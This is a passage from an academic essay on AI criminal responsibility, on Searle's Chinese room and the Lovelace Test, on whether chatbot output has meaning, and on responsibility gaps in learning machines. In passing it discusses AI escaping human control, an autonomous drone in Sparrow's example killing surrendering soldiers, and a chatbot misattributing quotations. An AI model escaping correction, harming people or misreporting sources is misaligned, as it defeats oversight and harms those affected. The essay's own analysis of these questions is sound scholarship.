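Liu Xianquan gives no method for measuring the percentages, and they seem to describe how humanlike a robot's abilities are rather than who controls it. He also draws opposite conclusions from them. At the weak stage, a larger human element makes the people involved more liable, because the developers gave the robot that element through its program. At the strong stage, the element is larger still but liability passes to the robot, so something other than the percentage must explain the change.

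The trade-off has a similar problem. He says that when a weak robot causes harm that nobody could foresee, neither the developer nor the user is liable, and the robot cannot be liable either. In this case, people have lost control of the outcome, but the robot has not gained it. Two parties can also control the same act, as when a learner drives a car with a second set of pedals for the instructor.

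Hihara (2022), in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（1）* ("Criminal law problems in the use of AI"), finds a related difficulty with weak AI. Hihara uses "weak" and "strong" in Searle's sense, holds that strong AI does not exist, and limits the study to weak AI. If nobody can work out why a highly automated car crashed, prosecutors may be unable to show that a more careful maker or user would have prevented it. There may then be nobody the law can hold responsible, even though the machine has no will of its own. Hihara also reports a worry that punishing the machine would mean giving up the search for the person who caused the harm.

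### Ye Liangfang and Liu Yanhong

Many of Liu Xianquan's opponents argue only that today's machines are too primitive to be criminals. Ye considers this half-hearted because it leaves open the possibility that later machines could be. Ye agrees that the debate should be about strong AI, but argues that no one can ever build it, citing cognition, consciousness and emotion.

The argument from cognition is much less convincing than it once was. Ye wrote in 2019 that machines succeed only in single domains, through large amounts of data and brute calculation, and that they had no way to learn anything truly new. Chatbots now work across many domains, and AI systems have proved new theorems.

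Ye's argument from consciousness doesn't depend on how well a machine performs. Ye holds that people cannot put consciousness into a machine and that it will not arise inside one, since human consciousness develops as a person grows up among others. Ye also sees a contradiction in the belief that machines will escape human control although people can always switch them off. If people can switch a machine off, Ye argues, it has no free will. But this confuses having a will with being free of other people's power. A burglar has a will when he breaks in, even though the police can lock him up.

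Ye's third argument is that punishing a robot is like playing music to an ox, because the punishment cannot serve its purpose of deterrence. According to Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Anselm Feuerbach, the law deters people because they expect the penalty to hurt more than the crime would please them. Ye argues that a robot neither enjoys its crime nor suffers when its data is deleted, so the threat cannot deter it.

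On this view, the precedent of punishing organisations doesn't support punishing robots either. A fine on a company reaches its shareholders and gives them a reason to run it better, and people made the decisions that led to the company's crime. If a robot really acted on its own, no people would have made those decisions. This seems a good reply to the analogy, though it leaves open whether a robot might respond to penalties without feeling them. A system that considered the likely penalty when choosing what to do could be deterred in practice, and whether that would count as punishment depends on what punishment is for.

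Liu Yanhong (2019), a criminal lawyer at Southeast University in Nanjing, attacked the whole debate in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI"). She accused colleagues of attaching the word "AI" to old problems and of inventing new ones. Automation, she wrote, means that a machine keeps repeating a process, while autonomy requires it to make its own choices. China had cash machines in 1987, and lawyers had not needed the concept of AI to discuss whether one can deceive a machine. She also saw nothing new in the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which people had described as the first killing by a robot. An automatic process had started and killed him, as in other industrial accidents.

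Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Liu Xianquan, because he places cash machines in a stage before AI. Her objection to the kind of penalty he proposes is more damaging. She points out that service centres delete data, change programs and scrap devices every day without a conviction. These measures are repairs, and they are justified because they work. They don't express blame, and a robot would feel them less than an ant would.

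She also pointed out a paradox in making laws now for machines that will be cleverer than people and have wills of their own. Such machines would have no reason to accept a legal scheme that people had designed for them, and might make laws for people instead. The proposed penalties add to the problem. People can alter a robot's program to keep it within human control only if they still have access to the program, in which case the robot was never entirely beyond their control.

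Liu Xianquan defended speculation as a precaution. If lawyers prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they will have worried unnecessarily, but if it comes and they are not ready, people may no longer be able to regulate it. Liu Yanhong asked whether lawyers should then also write rules for extraterrestrials and Iron Man. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since companies are trying to build more capable AI and nobody is building extraterrestrials. But preparation can do harm if it draws attention away from the people who make today's systems.

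Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("How criminal law should assess AI, from the standpoint of compliance"), describes some of the research as science-fiction criminal law and wants the law to assess what developers do with data and algorithms. Feng and Li (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* ("A legal and philosophical defence of denying that AI can be criminally responsible"), go further and reject the idea that strong AI would escape control. They regard both weak and strong AI products as machines that run on electricity and that people can control.

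### The Lovelace Test

American computer scientists had already proposed a criterion that defines the programmer's role more exactly. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) set out to replace Turing's test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a human. They complained that the test encourages trickery, and that the builders of such programs know they have only tried to fool people into thinking the program has a mind.

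Their own test takes its name from Ada Lovelace and her view that a computer would have to originate something before anyone should credit it with a mind. Say that a person H designs an artificial agent A, which produces an output o. The agent passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. A produces o, which might be a story, a piece of music or an idea.
2. The output is not a fluke of the hardware, but comes from processes that A can repeat.
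3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The third condition makes the designer the judge instead of a possible trickster. An audience may credit a program with a story because it doesn't know how the program works, but if the designer can explain the story by pointing to the stored plots and the rules for combining them, the machine seems to have originated nothing.

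A program passes the Lovelace test only if its programmer can't explain its result, even in hindsight. Surprise isn't enough, because programs often produce results that their programmers didn't expect, as Robert Marks notes in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* (2022). This criterion avoids the objection that Delacroix made to Turing. Samuel's checkers program would fail the test, because he could look up its weights and the records that had produced them.

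The second condition deals with accidents. In *The Lovelace Test Responds*, the blogger tra38 quotes an example in which a factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and designers see the result as the first step towards a new type of car. Nobody would say that the robot had originated the design, whether the cause was a hardware error or a bug that a programmer had introduced by accident. The hardware error fails the second condition. A bug can repeat reliably and so meet the second condition, but it fails the third once a programmer finds it.

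It is harder to say what could pass. Ferrucci and Bringsjord had built a story-writing program called Brutus, but they had designed the knowledge it drew on and could explain its stories. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci cite work on hypothetical machines that would compute things no ordinary computer can, including Hava Siegelmann's 1995 article on computation beyond the Turing limit. Such a machine is a natural candidate because its designer could not explain an output by working through an ordinary program. According to Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord later said that a novel might convince him if nobody had stored any of its passages in the machine beforehand.

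Language models can now write long stories without a store of ready-made passages, though they sometimes reproduce text from their training. Whether they pass depends on what counts as an explanation. If listing every multiplication that led to each word is enough, developers with time and the stored weights can always explain a language model's output, and no program on an ordinary computer could ever pass. If a person has to be able to follow the explanation, some current systems may already pass, but a new method of analysis could later make those systems fail without any change to them.

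According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl made the related complaint that the original test sets no clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a successor, Lovelace 2.0, in which a judge gives the machine a creative task with defined constraints. This version is easier to run, but it no longer depends on what the designer can explain.

The Lovelace Test and Liu Xianquan's theory can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Liu Xianquan accepts that deep learning has a "black box", meaning that scientists cannot say which part of the network produced the best result or convincingly explain why. Under the test's third condition, this is evidence that the machine originated something, but he still classes the machine as weak AI.

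### What "outside the program" could mean

In a 2018 article that Ye quotes, Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia wrote that a robot should bear criminal responsibility if it develops its own consciousness and will and then commits a serious offence outside the scope of its "designed and compiled program". Engineers would need a more precise definition to test for that last condition, because acting outside a program's scope can mean several things, and each meaning covers different machines.

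If acting outside the program means doing something the code does not determine, no working computer does it. Even a program that rewrites its own code does so because its earlier code contained an instruction to do so. Only a physical fault, such as an electrical disturbance that changes a stored number, can make the machine do something other than what its code, stored values, input and seed would have produced, and nobody would call such a fault a decision by the robot.

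The phrase could also mean outside the rules that a person wrote. That reading is far too broad, because trained Go programs and chatbots would then count as strong AI, and Liu Xianquan calls both weak.

A more natural reading is that the machine does something other than what its makers built it to do. In 2006, for example, Xu Ting exploited a faulty cash machine in China to withdraw more than 170,000 yuan, although his account held only about 170. He used his own card and the correct code, but the bank had not intended the machine to pay out a thousand times his balance.

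Liu Xianquan discusses the case to separate theft from fraud. In his view, someone who uses another person's card commits fraud by deceiving the machine's power of recognition, just as they would by deceiving a bank clerk into handing over the money. He considers Xu's crime theft because the card, the customer and the code were all genuine, so Xu deceived nothing and only exploited a mechanical fault. Liu Xianquan compares this to taking property from a person with a mental illness. He never suggests that the machine had begun to act for itself. If a bug caused the fault, the machine was following its program exactly when it paid out the money.

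"Outside the program" might instead mean outside what the designer could foresee. Samuel's checkers program of 1959 already meets this condition. Even Ye, who thinks that machines can never be criminals, accepts that learning robots will gradually become unpredictable to their designers. If the phrase means outside what the designer can explain, it matches the third condition of the Lovelace Test. The black boxes that Liu Xianquan calls weak AI may meet that condition too.

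Finally, the phrase could describe a machine that its makers can no longer correct. This is probably closest to what people fear when they talk about AI escaping control. But a program can escape its author's control without having a will. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, may contain very little code and still spread so far that its author can no longer control it.

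| "Outside the program" means outside... | Sense of control | What qualifies | Is it strong AI for Liu Xianquan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| what code, stored values, input and seed fix | Determination | Nothing, unless the hardware fails | No |
| the rules a person wrote | Specification | Trained Go programs and chatbots | No, weak AI |
| the intended function | Steering, until someone repairs the fault | The cash machine that paid Xu Ting | No, an ordinary robot |
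| what the designer could foresee | Prediction | Samuel's checkers program | No, it has no will of its own |
| what the designer can explain | Explanation | Possibly some deep learning systems | No, weak AI |
| what the maker can correct | Steering | A computer worm | No, it has no will of its own |

None of these readings picks out the machines he wants to call strong. One could combine several of them, for instance by requiring that the makers did not foresee the act and cannot explain or correct it. A worm containing a trained model might meet all three conditions, but this would only show that people had lost control of it in three ways.

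### Independent will as the real criterion

A defender of Liu Xianquan can say that the table is based on too literal a reading of a passing phrase, and that his real criterion is independent consciousness and will. Acting outside the program's control would then be only a sign that a robot has them. This interpretation fits the texts well. The sentence he wrote with Hu mentions consciousness and will first, and his own definition of strong AI depends on them. It also explains why he can class every deep learning system as weak, however little its makers understand it.

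Liu Xianquan writes that a strong robot would have systems and programs resembling the human brain, and that it would judge its acts by the ethical and legal norms contained in its program. Deleting that program, he says, would be the equivalent of killing the robot. He can't think that such a robot acts without a program, so by "outside" he must mean something like "not directed by the people who wrote it".

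Investigators might look more closely at a robot that did something its makers had neither planned nor foreseen, just as doctors take a patient's temperature although many different illnesses cause a fever. But doctors have other ways to find out which illness it is. Suppose that a delivery robot crosses at a red light and injures a cyclist. The engineers find that nobody wrote a rule that made it cross and that its training had given it too strong a preference for punctuality. They could describe this as a fault in the training or as a decision by the robot to put punctuality first. A court could not choose between these descriptions from the missing rule alone. It would need to know what a will is and how to recognise one in a machine.

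Liu Xianquan says that if a strong robot and its developer commit a crime together, both should be liable as accomplices. In such a case the robot may do exactly what the developer planned. If it is still a criminal in its own right, a machine can have a will of its own, and so be strong AI, while its output stays within its maker's intentions.

In his reply, he therefore saves his theory by giving up the control criterion. A robot is now strong because it has a will, and the programmer's loss of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. This brings him closer to Searle, whom he credits with the term "strong AI", although he attributes to Searle the view that Searle had set out to refute. Giving up the criterion also means that his dispute with Ye is about whether a machine could ever have consciousness and a will, and establishing who controlled the output cannot settle that.

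## The view that strong AI is a matter of mind, whoever controls the output

Searle's case against strong AI doesn't depend on how much control programmers have over what their machines print. He argued that running a program isn't enough to give a computer a mind, using a thought experiment in which the program works perfectly.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room.

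1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify every symbol by its shape.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
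5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write such good ones, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about stories in English. From outside, his Chinese answers look as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English stories. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that running the program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

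The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false.

Neither premise refers to the program's author. People write the rules in Searle's story, but this makes no difference to what the man understands. He would understand no Chinese if one linguist had written the whole book and could foresee every answer, and he would still understand none if thousands of people, all now dead, had written it and the answers astonished everyone outside. Searle wrote that a system could match a native speaker's answers without understanding Chinese, "regardless of how it was programmed".

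The most popular objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole replied that the answers still wouldn't be the man's. If someone asked the man in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer wouldn't describe his breakfast. Cole argued that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a distinct person, whose beliefs come from the program and its database.

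*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the room in another way. People outside can ask for the sum or product of any numbers, so the book can't list every answer and must contain general rules of arithmetic, which the paper counts as general knowledge. Searle could agree about the rules and still deny that the man knows the symbols stand for numbers. Both defenses concern what is in the room, so someone who accepts either could credit the room with understanding even if a programmer had planned every answer.

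### Original and derived intentionality

Searle wrote that when computers seem to have intentionality, it exists only in the minds of their programmers and users, a remark that can sound like the control criterion. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. A belief has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. Ink on paper has only derived intentionality, because it is about something only if people take it to be. When a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2 equals?", its programmers and users take the symbol to mean the number four, but Searle thought it meant nothing to the computer.

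The remark is about where the symbols' meaning comes from, not who determines which symbols appear. It gives users the same role as programmers, though a user may have had no part in making the program. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, also denied that programmers' intentions could give a system a meaning of its own. In his example, Chinese speakers write the rules in order to process Chinese, but the man in the room gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle thought nothing in the symbols themselves made any of these interpretations the right one.

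On this view, a machine doesn't acquire original intentionality when its programmer loses control of it. If no programmer meant anything by an output, the output lacks one possible source of derived meaning, but that doesn't give it meaning of its own.

Many philosophers think Searle was wrong to make meaning depend so heavily on interpretation. A photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who sees it mistakes him for someone else. According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols could likewise be about hamburgers if the computer were in a robot that could see and handle hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the man's symbols would come from a camera, but he wouldn't know this, and they would be only more squiggles to him. The dispute is about the machine's connection to hamburgers, which a programmer may or may not have planned.

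Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He held that all intentionality is derived, including our own, because we attribute beliefs to people and machines alike to predict what they will do. If so, a machine's lack of original intentionality doesn't distinguish it from us.

Fred Dretske gives the control criterion more support. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add, and that people add by using them. But he thought that a state could get genuine content from natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would apparently allow a machine with the right history of learning to have beliefs. On Dretske's theory, it matters whether a designer put a state into the machine or the machine learned it. But whether anyone could predict the state wouldn't matter, since a trainer might know in advance exactly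 what the machine would learn.

### Learned rules and the Chinese gym

The programs Searle discussed in 1980 were written by hand and could rarely surprise the people who wrote them. We can test whether learning makes a difference by changing what is in his Chinese room. The man now has a short book of hand-written rules for arithmetic and an enormous table of weights from training. He converts the Chinese symbols he receives into numbers, works through the table, draws a random number and hands out a symbol.

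Even a small language model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each token. Doing one every ten seconds without sleep, the man would need more than 300 years to produce one token, and he wouldn't know what it meant. Having carried out the training himself wouldn't help him understand it, because he would only have been adjusting numbers according to a formula.

Searle had already considered neural networks in his 1990 article. He pointed out that a machine that works one step at a time can compute anything a parallel network can. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one small part of a network. Together they give correct answers in Chinese, though none of them understands it. Searle held that the gym as a whole also had no way to learn what the words meant.

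In a companion article, *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain can. They also calculated that the gym would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of over 10,000 earths, to fully simulate a human brain, because a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with an average of 10<sup>3</sup> connections each. The Churchlands thought that if someone assembled all these people correctly, we should assume that the result would think, though they admitted there was no guarantee.

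The Churchlands compared Searle to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light because he is waving it about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle objected that electromagnetic waves produce light through their physical effects, whereas symbols, considered only as symbols, do nothing but bring about the program's next step. The Churchlands seem right that even if no man in Searle's Chinese gym understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the gym as a whole doesn't, but this doesn't show that the gym does understand.

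The Churchlands wrote that, given enough examples, a network's maker can train it to perform a function that "one is unable to specify". They didn't offer this as a reason to think the network had a mind. They agreed with Searle that his original Chinese room understands nothing, but had more hope for networks because networks work more like brains.

Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one got them from training and an engineer typed them into the other. They will give the same answers. The Churchlands would have no reason to say that only one of them thinks, and Searle would say that neither thinks merely by running its program. Someone who agrees with Dretske could treat them differently, since only the first has learned anything.

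Some recent writers apply Searle's conclusion to trained models without much argument. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) notes that the room has explicit rules while networks have learned weights, but treats both as manipulating symbols without understanding them. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) gives the brief reason that a language model hasn't built up its knowledge from its own experience.

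The linguist Emily Bender changed the thought experiment to fit training better. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes it, someone who doesn't know Thai, or even its alphabet, is shut in a library full of Thai books. There is no rule book, so any patterns have to come from the texts. Bender holds that this person could never work out what the words mean, because they have nothing in the world to connect the words with. This difficulty would remain whether a programmer wrote better rules or there was no programmer at all.

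### Whether language models mean what they say

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. Part of this disagreement is about language rather than minds, because a sentence might have a meaning even if whatever produced it has no mind. How much the designers decided does matter to this part of the disagreement.

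*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) contrasts chatbots with older systems that produce text, such as the systems behind a bank's form letters or a railway station's automatic signs. The designers of those systems decided which words would express which information, so one can explain a sign's meaning by what they intended. But when ChatGPT writes "those pieces" and seems to refer to a user's essays, no designer has chosen the phrase or what it refers to. The phrase would therefore be meaningless if meaning could come only from designers.

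In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's output has no literal meaning, because words need a speaker's intentions to have one and language models don't have the right intentions. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this to words that seem unambiguous, because an intention is also needed to settle which language or dialect the speaker is using. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada.

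Stone and Stojnić point out that three claims can't all be true: that chatbots produce meaningful text, that meaningful text requires an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. In a 2025 book that Stone and Stojnić discuss, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever instead hold that chatbots do have intentions. They defend the "whole hog" view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires.

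Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions. People sometimes say "tennis bat" when they intend to say "tennis racket", and they have still said "bat". Stone and Stojnić think it is that word because of the mechanism that selected it and the word's history of use, and that something similar can be true of a language model. They also argue that critics of chatbots rely on the text having a meaning, since statements that meant nothing could not be called false. In 2025, for example, critics could fault ChatGPT for praising an essay by the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had not retrieved, and for later attributing to her lines that she hadn't written.

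The slip of the tongue is not a decisive example, since the speaker still intended to say something in English. But the account does explain how a chatbot can state a falsehood without any human or machine intending to. It also means that a chatbot's sentences could be meaningful even if it has no mind and its designers never planned them. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) similarly argues that people really converse with chatbots, whether or not chatbots are conscious.

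Designers can also contribute to what an output means without deciding what the output will be. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank explains that the designers trained the network on millions of old cases and graded its outputs by how closely they matched human assessors' ratings. With other training data, the same network might have assessed people's political affiliation instead.

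The designers' choices therefore help explain why 550 is a credit score. But nobody chose the weights on the network's roughly 150,000 connections, and the bank can't tell Lucie which facts about her led to the number. Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of such outputs depends on things outside the system, such as its causal history. They set aside whether the system is conscious and whether strong AI is possible.

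Experiments have begun to test a related claim by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that language models can't interpret what people intend to communicate. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) examined the internal states of six models as they read messages, for example from someone sharing a finished project. A simple classifier could detect from these states whether the sender wanted recognition or an evaluation, but by default three of the models didn't respond in the way the sender wanted.

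*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", which are odd because the speaker seems to take back what she has said. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, but they seemed to be recalling a rule rather than reasoning about the speaker. These results suggest that some models represent people's intentions, at least in part, though a model could do that without having intentions of its own.

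### Four combinations of mind and control

If mind and control are separate matters, there should be examples of every combination.

| | Has a mind | Has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else controls the output** | An actor reciting a script | An adding machine |
| **No one else controls the output** | A stray dog | A hurricane |

An actor understands what she is saying, even though a playwright wrote her words and anyone with the script can predict them. Searle himself gave the adding machine and the hurricane as examples of things without intentionality, and he thought it natural to attribute mental states to dogs.

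Artefacts can also fill the table. Searle accepted that people might someday build a thinking machine, if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Its makers could let it speak freely or give it a script, as the actor has. A pair of dice could replace the hurricane. Supporters of strong AI can fill the table too, because if the right program is enough for a mind, it is enough whether or not the programmer can predict its output.

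The example of the actor shows that someone else can control the output of a thing that has a mind. One might object that the playwright controls only the actor's words, and that the actor could still walk off the stage. Control over everything a person thinks and wants would be a much more troubling case, but the control criterion is about a system's output.

### Lack of control as evidence of a mind

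A supporter of the control criterion could accept the table and still say that a machine is more likely to have a mind if nobody controls its output. Searle gave some support to this idea in discussing a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that it would be rational to believe the robot had mental states if we knew nothing more about it, but said we would stop believing this if we could explain its behaviour without assuming a mind. He said we think apes and dogs have minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us.

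This makes explanation the most relevant sense of control. If the makers can fully explain what a machine does without mentioning beliefs or desires, we lose one reason for thinking it has them. If they can't, we keep that reason, but only provisionally. Searle thought we would lose it just by learning that the robot ran a formal program, and the makers of a language model know that it runs one even if they can't explain its answers. Searle's claim depends on the Chinese room argument, so people who reject that argument needn't accept the claim.

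The evidence is weak even for them, because large networks are hard to explain whether or not they have minds. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a mind. She estimates that its makers would be unable to explain its behaviour 90% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it did not. When she learns that they can't explain it, her probability should rise to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.594), or about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever mindless systems are also likely to baffle their makers. Unpredictability alone is even weaker evidence, because mindless things such as dice are also unpredictable.

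Knowing whether a programmer specified the output can be more informative, at least about what a particular sentence shows. Searle remarked that he could easily program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy". Anyone who knew he had written that line would have no reason to take it as a sign of the computer's feelings. A chatbot may print the same words without anyone having written a rule that produces them. Its output can still be explained without a mind, because the chatbot learned from a vast amount of text in which people tell each other they are in love.

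## The view that learning leaves no one in control of the output

Some philosophers think that once a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. Their view differs from that of Samuel, who took the credit for his program's moves, and Liu Xianquan, who would blame a strong robot for its own crimes. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines can neither predict nor control what the machines do in a particular situation, so it is unjust to hold the makers responsible for it. The result is a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should bear responsibility for a harm but no one meets the conditions for bearing it.

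### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different courses of action.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and this gives the operator control over it.
3. A learning machine can change the rules by which it acts while people are using it, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
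4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that situation.

The second step is about how people normally divide responsibility. Everyone knows roughly what a candle does, even without a manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle that is working normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects to have to control an explosion.

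Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible, even when no machine has learned anything. A technician on Earth might be steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, she isn't to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will become more common as people come to depend on learning machines.

Matthias then supposes that the rover learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it still falls into a hole, the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the fatal decision relied on experience the rover had gathered on Mars. In another example, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer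 may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise everyone's waiting time, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

Matthias's remaining example is a program for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and isn't responsible for a false alarm if people knew about the program's limitations. But this example fits his argument less well than the others, because although the programmer couldn't foresee which healthy patient would get a false alarm, he had chosen which kind of mistake would be more common.

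Matthias writes that a learning machine's errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", though he doesn't propose blaming it. He sets aside whether such machines are really intelligent, because the responsibility gap concerns the people involved. By the control criterion, the lift in his example would be strong AI, since no programmer controls when it comes, but his argument doesn't require the lift to be intelligent.

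### What the programmer loses with each kind of system

Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. At first, the programmer is a "coder" who has the same full control as the programmer of a cash machine, so any mistake in the program is hers.

The programmer first loses control over the order of events. An expert system, such as one for diagnosing engine faults, contains facts and rules written in a form of logic. A separate search routine determines which rules to apply and when, and the programmer may not know how it does this. Matthias doesn't consider this a serious loss because the programmer can still read and correct every rule.

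With a neural network, the programmer can't read what the system has learned. She can only give it test cases and see what it does, and she has no list of what it has failed to learn. Matthias compares this to the examinations people use to find out what others know. Researchers have since found ways to look inside networks, as Anthropic did when it traced how Claude adds, so Matthias was too pessimistic in treating them as completely closed.

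Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also means there is no finished product, because the systems Matthias has in mind keep learning while in use. Suppose software controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, and a week-long conference is held on floor 34. The software should learn to leave idle lifts at that floor, and to stop when the conference ends. Its maker can't test it once and for all, because it keeps changing. She also has to allow mistakes, since it learns by trying things that may not work.

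Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, the programmer generates many random strings of turns, such as RLRL and LLRR (R for right, L for left). The computer discards strings that lead into walls and combines the more successful ones. If RLRL and LLRR swap their second halves, they produce RLRR and LLRL. The programmer doesn't write the solution, but she still decides what the letters mean. In genetic programming, the result of the evolution is itself a program, and Matthias thinks the programmer loses even this control.

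Autonomous agents, such as robots or programs that search the internet, also act out of their maker's sight, so she may not learn of a fault until long after it has caused damage, as Wiener had feared.

The programmer first loses the ability to specify the machine's behavior, then much of her ability to explain and predict it, and finally some of her ability to steer it. According to Matthias, the environment gains the control she loses, because users and surroundings increasingly shape what the machine does. But some of these losses can occur without the others. If a company fixes a chatbot's weights before release, it can test the same network its users will get. Users can still put the chatbot in situations nobody tested, but Matthias's claim about machines that never stop changing doesn't apply to it.

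### Sparrow's robot war criminal

Neither the lift nor the rover has reasons of its own for what it does. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a machine that does. An unmanned aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no targeting error, and the machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow considers whom to charge instead, and rejects each candidate:

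- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk in sending the weapon out. Sparrow thinks this is a good reason to blame an officer whose artillery shells land off target, but not one whose weapon really chooses its own targets.
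- The machine itself is the last candidate, but Sparrow shares Ye's doubt about punishing something that cannot suffer. He adds that it would have to suffer in such a way that, if it later turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had done it a serious wrong.

Child soldiers present a similar problem. They make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be morally responsible. Sparrow expects robot weapons to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future. He believes a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias draws no such conclusion about learning machines in general, because he thinks society can't do without them.

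Sparrow's argument supports Matthias's less than it first appears to. Matthias thinks a maker is excused if she can't predict or control the particular act. But Sparrow, drawing a comparison with artillery, says the officer could still be responsible if a weapon's autonomy amounted only to unpredictability. He finds a gap in responsibility only when the weapon acts on something like its own beliefs and desires, and few people would say that a lift does that.

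Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for the act. This is doubtful even when the agent is a person. Someone who hires a killer shares responsibility for the murder, even if the killer acts freely. An officer who could have kept the weapon in its hangar controlled whether it would hurt anyone, though she couldn't choose whom.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, wants responsibility to stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but argues that a commander may also do wrong by rejecting AI. The commander might choose a human process because it is more predictable, even though it is slower and worse at telling civilians from soldiers. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss "Hard AI Crimes", which have no identifiable culpable person. They think one could make a coherent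 case for punishing the AI, partly by analogy with companies, but they prefer modest changes to the laws that apply to people.

### Releasing a machine that will sometimes do harm

One can accept that makers don't control a learning machine's particular acts and still hold them responsible for releasing it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, argued that a designer bears full responsibility for an agent that cannot modify its own table of behaviour, and retains strong moral responsibility even for one that can modify all of it and learn. One reason to agree is that the designer herself decides to release the agent, before it has learned anything from its users. The roboticists Murphy and Woods, quoted in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, proposed a rule for this decision that forbids people to deploy a robot unless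 the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

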